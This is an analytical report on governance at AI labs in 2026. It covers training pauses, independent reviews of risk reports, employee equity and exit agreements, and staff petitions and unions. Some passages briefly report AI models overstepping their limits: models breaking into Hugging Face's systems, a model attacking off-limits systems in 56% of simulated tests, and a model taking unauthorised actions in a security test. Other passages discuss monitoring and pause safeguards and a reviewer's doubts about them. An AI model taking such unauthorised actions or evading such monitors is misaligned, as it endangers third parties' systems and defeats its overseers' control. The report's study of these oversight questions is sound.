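Meanwhile, OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept many Astra jobs on hold but continued some training and testing under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on August 28 and disclosed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for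 release. It released Astra two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. OpenAI can argue that it did specify them, because it had described new requirements for isolating and monitoring its models. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising these measures when it should already have had a standard. This objection seems right about the framework, even if the new measures were good, because the rule left the safeguards unspecified and OpenAI then specified them while a finished product was waiting.

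OpenAI had evidence for going ahead, though it came from tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Neither announcement identifies who ordered the pause or approved the restart, and neither mentions the SAG or the SSC.

The company also gave lower-level employees some authority to pause activity. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff who had linked suspicious activity to the test advised that stopping it was not required. Under the new rule, uncertainty would have been sufficient reason to stop it.

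### Anthropic changes course

On August 14, Anthropic said that no pause would be required if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The two statements may be compatible if the pause was a temporary measure while Anthropic put those safeguards in place. Still, anyone who relied on the August statement would have had little reason to suspect a pause.

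On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.) Smaller-scale research continues. No incident had prompted the delay, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary. In late October Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

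Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a fifteenth of the delay. A small effect is to be expected when rivals keep training and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number deserves some scepticism.

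Six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to fix problems that would otherwise have ended up in the new model. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner made a similar point about OpenAI's pause. According to Axios, she thinks pacing means that labs give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay can guarantee this.

### What an outside reviewer could check

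Directors who doubt an executive's account of the risks could ask for an independent review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried out the role of reviewer at Anthropic in 2026. The first major document it reviewed was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But the main reason it gave in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also unsure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

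METR had access to examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research, and separately found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, though the timing does not prove that METR's work caused the disclosure. Directors who had seen only the August report would have had outdated information about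 the pace of progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others speed up too. That worry is reasonable, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that the company controls. Directors can ask for the originals, and they could use METR's findings to decide what to request. This would help with the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model that a board rarely knows enough to overrule executives. The LTBT's new right to request reviews could help its trustees in the same way.

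A reviewer who reads all of Anthropic's results will not reliably find a serious problem if the company's methods might miss it. Reviewers also need the company's cooperation to get access. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October urged it to keep that promise (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

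### Should executives have this much discretion?

The labs have good arguments for flexibility. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. Much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, and by 2026 it needed rewriting. A strict rule could require expensive work on an outdated threat while a new one went unnoticed.

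Anthropic also argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by stopping alone, because developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace of development and the careful company would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Executives can act faster than a board. OpenAI needed to shut off risky jobs immediately after the breach, and directors with other careers could hardly have approved each shutdown.

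Critics reply that discretion makes safety depend on the people who have the most to gain from a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment. He also thought OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision because they could leave, though they had no vote on it.

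Executives have used their discretion both to abandon safety commitments and to act cautiously. OpenAI's executives let the Superalignment promise lapse, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But OpenAI also paused despite the expense, and Amodei delayed a model when no incident had forced him to.

The labs' best arguments also justify less discretion than the labs have. Anthropic's worry about rivals is a reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but a board could judge what rivals are doing as well as a chief executive could. Speed matters much more for stopping a dangerous training run than for restarting it. A lab could let executives and on-call staff stop a run immediately, but require independent directors to review an outside report and vote before it resumed. OpenAI's large run had been on hold for weeks by August 28, so there was time for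 such a vote.

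## What employee equity does to staff power

Staff who threaten to leave a lab have influence only if they can afford to go. Much of their pay is equity, a claim on part of the company's value, and the terms of that equity determine how much they keep when they quit. Some have already made so much from their equity that they no longer need the job.

### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, whatever it is worth by then. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee one share for free. OpenAI long used its own instrument, the profit participation unit (PPU), which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially a right to future profits. Its newer grants include RSUs, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from the financial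 adviser Aspiriant.

Most of these instruments carry only money, at least at first.

| Instrument | What it is worth | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The share price minus the fixed price | None until the employee buys the share |
| RSU | The share price | None until the employee receives the share |
| PPU (OpenAI) | A slice of future profits | None |
| Class A share (Anthropic) | The share price | One |
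| Class E share (Anthropic) | Nothing | Only on certain limited matters |

Even ordinary shares in OpenAI give an employee no say in appointing directors.

Employees earn their equity gradually, usually over four years, in a process called vesting. Vesting traditionally starts with a "cliff", meaning that nothing vests for a year and then 25% vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

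Anthropic's chief financial officer has such a grant, though few employees will ever receive one as large. *Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure to the US securities regulator, reports an option on 14 million shares at $1.299 each. A quarter vested in April 2025, and a forty-eighth vests each month after that while Rao stays. On November 27, 2026, Rao bought 830,000 shares for about $1.1 million and sold them the same day for about $75 million. Quitting then would have meant losing roughly 5 million unvested options, worth about $440 million at $90 a share.

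Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees mainly cash out through tender offers, in which the company buys their shares or arranges for investors to buy them. The company decides when to hold a tender offer, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

A stock listing eventually ends that control, but first comes a lock-up, a period in which existing holders have agreed not to sell. Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The company releases shares in stages, and on the first day of trading its staff, former staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, but nobody has published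 how many were sold.

### What an engineer loses by leaving

Suppose an engineer at a private lab has a four-year grant of 40,000 shares worth $100 each, or $4 million in total. After two years, half of the grant has vested. The lab then holds a tender offer that lets each holder sell half of their vested shares, so this engineer could sell $1 million worth.

| What happens | Vested half ($2 million) | Unvested half ($2 million) | Cash from the tender offer |
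|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer stays | Keeps it | Earns it over two years | $1 million |
| The engineer resigns | Keeps it | Loses it | $1 million, if former staff can sell |
| The lab fires the engineer | Keeps it | Loses it | $1 million, if former staff can sell |
| The engineer leaves and the lab bars them from the offer | Keeps it, but can't sell yet | Loses it | Nothing |
| The engineer leaves and the lab cancels vested equity | Loses it | Loses it | Nothing |

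An engineer loses the same $2 million in equity whether they resign or are fired. But an engineer who resigns can find another job first, and a rival that wants them badly enough can replace the lost equity.

The harm from being barred from the tender offer is less obvious, because the engineer still owns $2 million on paper. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that the shares will be worthless by the next chance to sell, and a 60% chance that the price will be unchanged. The shares they could have sold for $1 million are then worth $600,000 to them on average, so being barred costs them $400,000. It also leaves them without cash when they lose their salary.

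Options make leaving even harder. Many companies give a departing employee about 90 days to use vested options. If the engineer had options to buy at $20 a share instead of the shares themselves, they would need $400,000, and possibly more for tax, to buy 20,000 shares that they could not yet sell.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even admit that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the report. People who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. In the worked example, refusing could increase a departing employee's loss from $2 million to the full $4 million.

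Employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Employees think of vested equity as pay they have already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that, by his account, made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, he called the provision a mistake and said he had not known about it but should have.

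Piper published a second report four days later, based on leaked documents. One of them, dated April 10, 2023 and signed by Altman, set up the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper wrote that several passages gave the company almost arbitrary power over former employees' equity. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed documents with similar terms, and it concluded that Altman did know.

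Altman may have signed the document without reading it closely, as chief executives often do. If so, he approved sweeping powers over his own employees' pay without checking what they were. OpenAI never used the clause, but that matters little, because someone deciding whether to sign could not know that it never would, and the threat worked as long as they believed it.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it also released "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on LessWrong, raised the possibility that well-known safety researchers were among those who never got the message. Outsiders could not easily check, because anyone still bound by an agreement could not say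 so. Altman invited former staff who were worried about their agreements to contact him, which meant identifying themselves to the company they might want to criticise.

A company can promise not to cancel equity and still not let people sell it. OpenAI did let former employees take part in its next two large sales, but a private company can set new terms for each sale.

### The end of the cliff

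OpenAI has since made it easier for new employees to keep some equity if they leave early. It cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish the cliff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports that xAI had made a similar change that summer.

An engineer with the $4 million grant from the example would have left with nothing under the old rule if the lab had fired them after eleven months. If the shares vest evenly from the first day, the same engineer keeps about $917,000.

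OpenAI ended its vesting restriction for new hires with the stated aim of letting them take risks "without fear of being let go" before they had any equity, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. OpenAI probably meant ambitious projects more than arguments with management, but an employee who objects to a release in their first year now has less to lose. The change helps only a little because most of the grant is still unvested at that point.

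### Billions in cash, and offers from rivals

The sales have grown quickly.

| Sale | Buyer | Amount | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late 2024 | SoftBank | $1.5 billion | $10 million each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Outside investors | $6.6 billion | $30 million each |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Outside investors | Less than the $5 billion to $6 billion available | At least a year's service |
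| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI itself | About $7 billion | Not public |

About 400 current and former OpenAI employees were due to sell shares in the 2024 offer, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees* (2024). More than 600 sold in October 2025, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*. Those 75 therefore sold about $2.25 billion in total, and the others averaged around $8 million each. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI bought the shares in the August 2026 sale with its own money, at roughly the valuation of its March funding round.

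Anthropic's staff were less eager to sell. Investors had lined up $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* (2026), but many employees kept their shares. SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026) attributes this to optimism about the company. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) suggests that some may also have expected a better price after a listing. They were right, since the November listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. But waiting was risky. Pau's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes how shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

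The most sought-after researchers can also make a fortune by changing employers. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's people signing bonuses of $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, so the figure deserves some caution, but by December press reports, including Telecomlive's *OpenAI makes big change in its compensation policy*, also put the top packages for AI researchers above $100 million. The size of the packages OpenAI used to recruit from Thinking Machines Lab in January 2026 is not public.

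A $100 million offer would cover the engineer's unvested $2 million fifty times over, but only a few people get one. Most employees would have to weigh their unvested shares against a much more ordinary job offer or no offer at all.

### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October 2026 their combined shares were worth about $99 billion at the last private price, which made the pledges worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the offer price a month later, the pledges were worth $112 billion. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can legally change their minds, and they have not decided when they will give or to whom. If they fulfill the pledges, each will still have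 about $4 billion at the offer price.

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares too. The company matches each share with three of its own for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. Canelakes reports that about half the staff take part, and cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion of its own shares at $95 a share.

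Employees who give shares away have less of their own money riding on the share price, but the match gives them a new reason to care about it. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that an employee has $4 million in shares and pledges $1 million of it with a three-for-one match. If the price halves while the charity still holds all the stock, the employee loses $1.5 million and the charity loses $2 million. An employee who joined Anthropic to do good might mind the charity's loss more.

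Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has a similar effect. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the initial 5% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) presents this as an advantage because more growth means a larger share of the company for the public good. That is true, but the arrangement also gives employees who care about the public good another argument for growth. Someone who wants to delay a model would have to show that the delay is worth more than the donations it might prevent.

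### Does equity silence staff or free them?

One view is that equity gives staff a stake in the company's growth and keeps them quiet. An employee who speaks up may be fired and lose unvested shares, or may lower the price of the shares they own. The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI's contracts required people to stay silent to keep equity they had already earned. Less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew that threat, a group of whistleblowers publicly accused it of putting growth first and using the agreements to stop workers from raising concerns, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.

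The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because several prominent safety researchers had just quit and reporters were looking for critics. The group might have spoken out that month anyway. One member, Kokotajlo, had refused to sign when he still expected refusing to cost him most of what he owned.

The opposite view is that wealth and outside offers make staff independent. An employee who has sold $8 million of stock or has an offer from Meta can afford to be fired, and so can tell a chief executive that a release is a bad idea. The departures from Thinking Machines Lab show that people with good offers do leave, but they don't show that these people object to anything on safety grounds.

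The events of November 2023 fit both views. Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff power over the board, and a pending share sale gave them a reason to use that power to support Altman.

The two views are partly about different kinds of wealth. Cash from shares an employee has already sold should make objecting easier, while shares that haven't vested or can't yet be sold should make it harder. A tender offer therefore probably makes the employees who sell in it freer to object, and a large new grant makes them less free again. Both views predict a rise in resignations or criticism after a share sale, so such a rise would not favor either one. The views differ on whether employees with more equity object more overall than employees with less.

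Comparing rich employees with poorer ones won't show how equity affects their willingness to challenge their lab. The richest joined early, when labs were small and attracted people who worried about AI risk, and they are often senior enough to object in private and be heard. A better test would compare employees whose equity differs by luck. Suppose two engineers joined the same lab six months apart with grants of the same dollar value, and the share price doubled in between. The earlier one's equity is now worth twice as much, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. With enough such pairs, a researcher could see which group more often raised safety concerns, refused work or signed critical letters. Anthropic's rule that only people with a year's service could sell offers another comparison, between employees who just qualified and those who just missed out.

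Either study would need to count objections from people who stayed, because researchers who are free to leave may do so without disagreeing with anyone, for example to retire or to earn $100 million at a rival.

Almost none of this evidence is public. Outsiders know the size of the sales, the limits and roughly how many people sold, but not who sold, what those people still had to lose or what they said in meetings. Disclosures like Rao's cover directors, top executives and very large stockholders, not the engineers who test models. The labs have the share records and may also have records of many of the objections, but no lab is known to have published a comparison of the two or given an outside researcher the data to make one.

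## Petitions, unions and collective refusal by staff

A lab can easily ignore an employee who objects alone, and it loses fairly little by firing them. Staff at AI labs have therefore often objected together, by signing letters, threatening to quit and, at Google DeepMind, seeking a union. The most powerful campaign was a letter in November 2023 in which 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. No later campaign has involved nearly as large a share of a lab's staff, and most have made no threats.

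### How joint action can change a decision

A letter shows both executives and staff how many people object. Executives may not know this if staff hide their doubts from their managers. A researcher who thinks nobody else is worried will probably keep quiet, and a list of 300 colleagues corrects that belief. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, gave this as a reason for signing a petition in July 2026, writing in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that it "helps establish common knowledge".

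Joint action can also threaten the company with the loss of labour. Suppose *n* people sign a letter, each has a chance *q* of quitting if management refuses, and replacing each one costs *c*. If the plan they object to is worth *V* to the company, management saves money by giving in when

*n* × *q* × *c* > *V*.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that *q*, the chance that a signer quits if the company refuses the petition, is 10%. If 4,000 engineers sign and each would cost $250,000 to replace, refusing costs the company $100 million on average. If only 20 researchers sign but each would cost $50 million to replace, the average cost is the same. Executives may therefore care more about who signed than about how many did.

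Publicity makes it more damaging for a lab to refuse its staff's demands, because customers, legislators and possible recruits read the letter too. This publicity can hurt the lab even when nobody intends to quit.

Staff at rival labs have a further reason to act together. If engineers at one lab block a military contract, a rival can take it unless its engineers object too. The same applies to slowing down, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows down alone falls behind. The companies can't easily solve this, because antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back. But American law generally lets competitors petition the government together, so a joint appeal to Washington is one of the legally safer ways for people at different labs to cooperate.

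### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. A company can't lawfully fire two engineers for jointly complaining about their pay or hours.

A letter about what the company builds has a much weaker claim to legal protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may appeal to legislators and the public about their interests as employees, but that some causes are too remote from those interests to be protected. A letter about military drones or runaway AI could well be too remote. Staff would have a better case if they tied their demand to their own working conditions, for instance by asking for the right to turn down certain assignments.

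The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. Supervisors are people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Many senior researchers at labs lead teams, so the Act may not protect some of the people a lab would least like to lose.

Refusing work is riskier than signing a letter. Employees can lawfully strike over pay or conditions, but the company may hire permanent replacements. The law generally doesn't protect people who stay at work and refuse only some of their tasks. A team that refused to train a particular model but kept doing its other work could probably be fired the same day.

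Employees who think their company has punished them illegally must file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, normally within six months. The usual remedy is reinstatement with back pay. *Labor Strife and Peace* (LeClercq, 2025) argues that protection for nonunion workers who protest has gradually eroded, and that current doctrine gives employers opportunities to fire workplace agitators.

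### How a British union wins recognition

In Britain, a company that recognises a union agrees to bargain with it as the representative of a defined group of workers. If the company refuses recognition, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body. The committee checks whether the union has enough support in the group and can order a ballot, whose result binds the employer.

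The union now needs only more yes votes than no votes. Before a 2025 Act changed the rules, at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote yes. In a group of 1,200, that meant 480 yes votes, whereas now 301 are enough if 601 people vote.

When the committee imposes recognition, the employer must bargain about pay, hours and holidays, but it does not have to discuss which customers it serves or which models it trains. The union can still raise those two subjects and offer to drop other demands in return for concessions on them.

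### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Demand | Signers and share of staff | Management's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build technology for war | About 4,000, roughly 5% | Defended the work, then agreed not to renew it | Google left the project, and banned AI weapons work until 2025 |
| Google DeepMind letter, 2024 | Cut off military users | Nearly 200, about 5% of DeepMind | Pointed to existing policies | No known change |
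| Google DeepMind union drive, 2025–2026 | Recognition, and a right to refuse projects | Support not public; would cover 1,000 to 1,200 people | Held talks but did not agree to recognition | Vote expected |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | Refuse military use for mass surveillance and autonomous killing | 573 at Google (about 0.3%) and 93 at OpenAI (about 1%) | OpenAI made a Pentagon deal, as Google did later | OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance |
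| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI if necessary | 1,324 by early August; 394 at OpenAI (about 4%) | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | No known international effort |

### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google's staff learned that their company was helping, thousands signed a letter in spring 2018 telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google should not be in the business of war. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned.

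In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google continued to do other work for the military.

The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though leaked emails showed hopes of later business worth $250 million a year. If 1% of the 4,000 signers had quit and each had cost $250,000 to replace, Google would have lost $10 million. That is slightly more than the first contract but far less than the later business, so the cost of replacing staff alone doesn't explain the retreat very well. Bad publicity and the fear of putting off recruits probably mattered too.

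The staff protest against Project Maven is still the clearest case of employees at a major AI developer changing a decision that executives had defended. But it changed only Google's part in the project, and other contractors took over the work. Staff also won a pledge that Google would not build AI for weapons, but management could withdraw it without asking them, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

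### Google DeepMind's letters and union drive

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter about reports that Google was selling cloud services and AI to militaries, including Israel's. They asked the lab's leaders to investigate, cut off any military users and set up a new body to prevent future military use. Management replied that Google already had policies on this. In August, signers told Time they had received no meaningful response.

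After Google dropped its weapons pledge, some London staff tried to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), reportedly about 300 by April 2025. A union would let them keep bargaining after a letter had failed and give them a legal process that management could not simply ignore.

After talks about voluntary recognition failed, the unions CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee on November 12, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

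The union would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles according to Bot Mutiny, but 1,200 in London according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*. Steinhorn said on December 1 that the vote was coming soon, and no result is known yet. Two organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of those eligible would vote.

The union drive arose in large part from concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The organisers want an agreement with Google that lets staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially work that would help militaries automate killing or governments carry out surveillance. Google would not have to bargain about this even if the union won. If Google did agree, staff could rely on the right only if it were also in their individual contracts, because British collective agreements are not normally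 enforceable in court.

A right to refuse to work on a project would protect the individuals who used it, but it would stop the project only if so many people refused that Google could not staff it anywhere. Since Google also has AI researchers in California, a London union probably could not block a project by itself.

In November 2026 Google separately agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, describes this as a chance to talk to employees across the country. The agreement doesn't oblige Google to bargain with Prospect.

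### Staff letters in the Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. In late February the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

During that dispute, staff at Google and OpenAI, two of Anthropic's rivals, published a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. Lee (2026) reported in Business Insider that the letter was open to current and former employees of both companies and opposed the same two uses at their own companies. If all three companies refused, the Pentagon could not obtain those uses simply by switching from Anthropic to Google or OpenAI.

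WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counts 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI, and reports that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, endorsed the letter. Dean's support probably mattered more than several hundred ordinary signatures, because it showed Google's management that someone at the top of its research staff shared the objection.

OpenAI nevertheless announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included similar limits. Two of its researchers publicly criticised the deal, according to WrittenlyHub. Within days, OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance, and Altman conceded that the company had rushed. Customers and outside critics were also complaining, so the staff were only partly responsible for the change. Google also later agreed to let the US military use its models.

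The signers tried to stop the Pentagon from playing the labs off against one another, but they failed on the main question. They could not bind their employers, and fewer than 1% of Google's staff had signed.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest joint petition by lab staff so far came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The signers wrote that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask any company to slow down now.

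The statement appeared in the name of all its signers, and public accounts do not show who drafted it. According to Allwork.Space, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. Korbak and colleagues credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October, with coining the term "pacing". Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so management was involved in the petition.

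akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signer list saved on the first day, counts 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Later that day Andrew Trask compared a newer count with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
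|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The figure for Google is too high, because the headcount seems to cover only DeepMind while some signers work elsewhere in the company. Willison noted that the total number of signers had reached 1,324 by August 2. OpenAI's count eventually rose to 394, just under 4% of its staff in July. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody from xAI seemed to have signed.

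The names were more impressive than the percentages, and included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 people signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy, but others may have worried about their jobs even though the request was so mild.

Critics objected to the petition for opposing reasons. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Sinofsky's remark is fair to Amodei, who runs a lab, but not to an engineer, who can stop only their own work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that the petition played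 down the danger of AI killing everyone.

Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risks were or whether it was time to slow down. Such wording helps gather signatures, but it also let executives endorse the petition without changing their plans.

### What followed, and what the petition caused

Executives took several steps on pacing in the months after the petition. On July 29, Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Altman matched the promise the same day and said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later,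 Altman wrote that OpenAI would not wait for Congress before pacing its work, and that pacing did not mean stopping, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run.

Most of this has a better explanation than the petition. Altman attributed OpenAI's training pause to the Hugging Face breach. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the petition came out, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, notes that Amodei's September essay appeared days after an employee had quit over safety. The signers had not asked for outside evaluators or for a delay at Anthropic.

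The breach in particular could have prompted both the signatures and the executives' change of tone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes widespread alarm about it inside the labs. If it frightened both engineers and chief executives, their views would have shifted in the same direction even without a petition.

The petition probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. Altman and Amodei could point to hundreds of their own staff, and each knew that people at the other's company agreed. The petition also popularised a word that sounded less drastic than "pause". These effects are plausible but hard to measure. One test is whether OpenAI's leaders were already planning any of these steps before July 28, but checking that would require internal records.

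Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, disagreed with the signers. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg criticised rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. Meta is not known to have changed any plan because of the petition.

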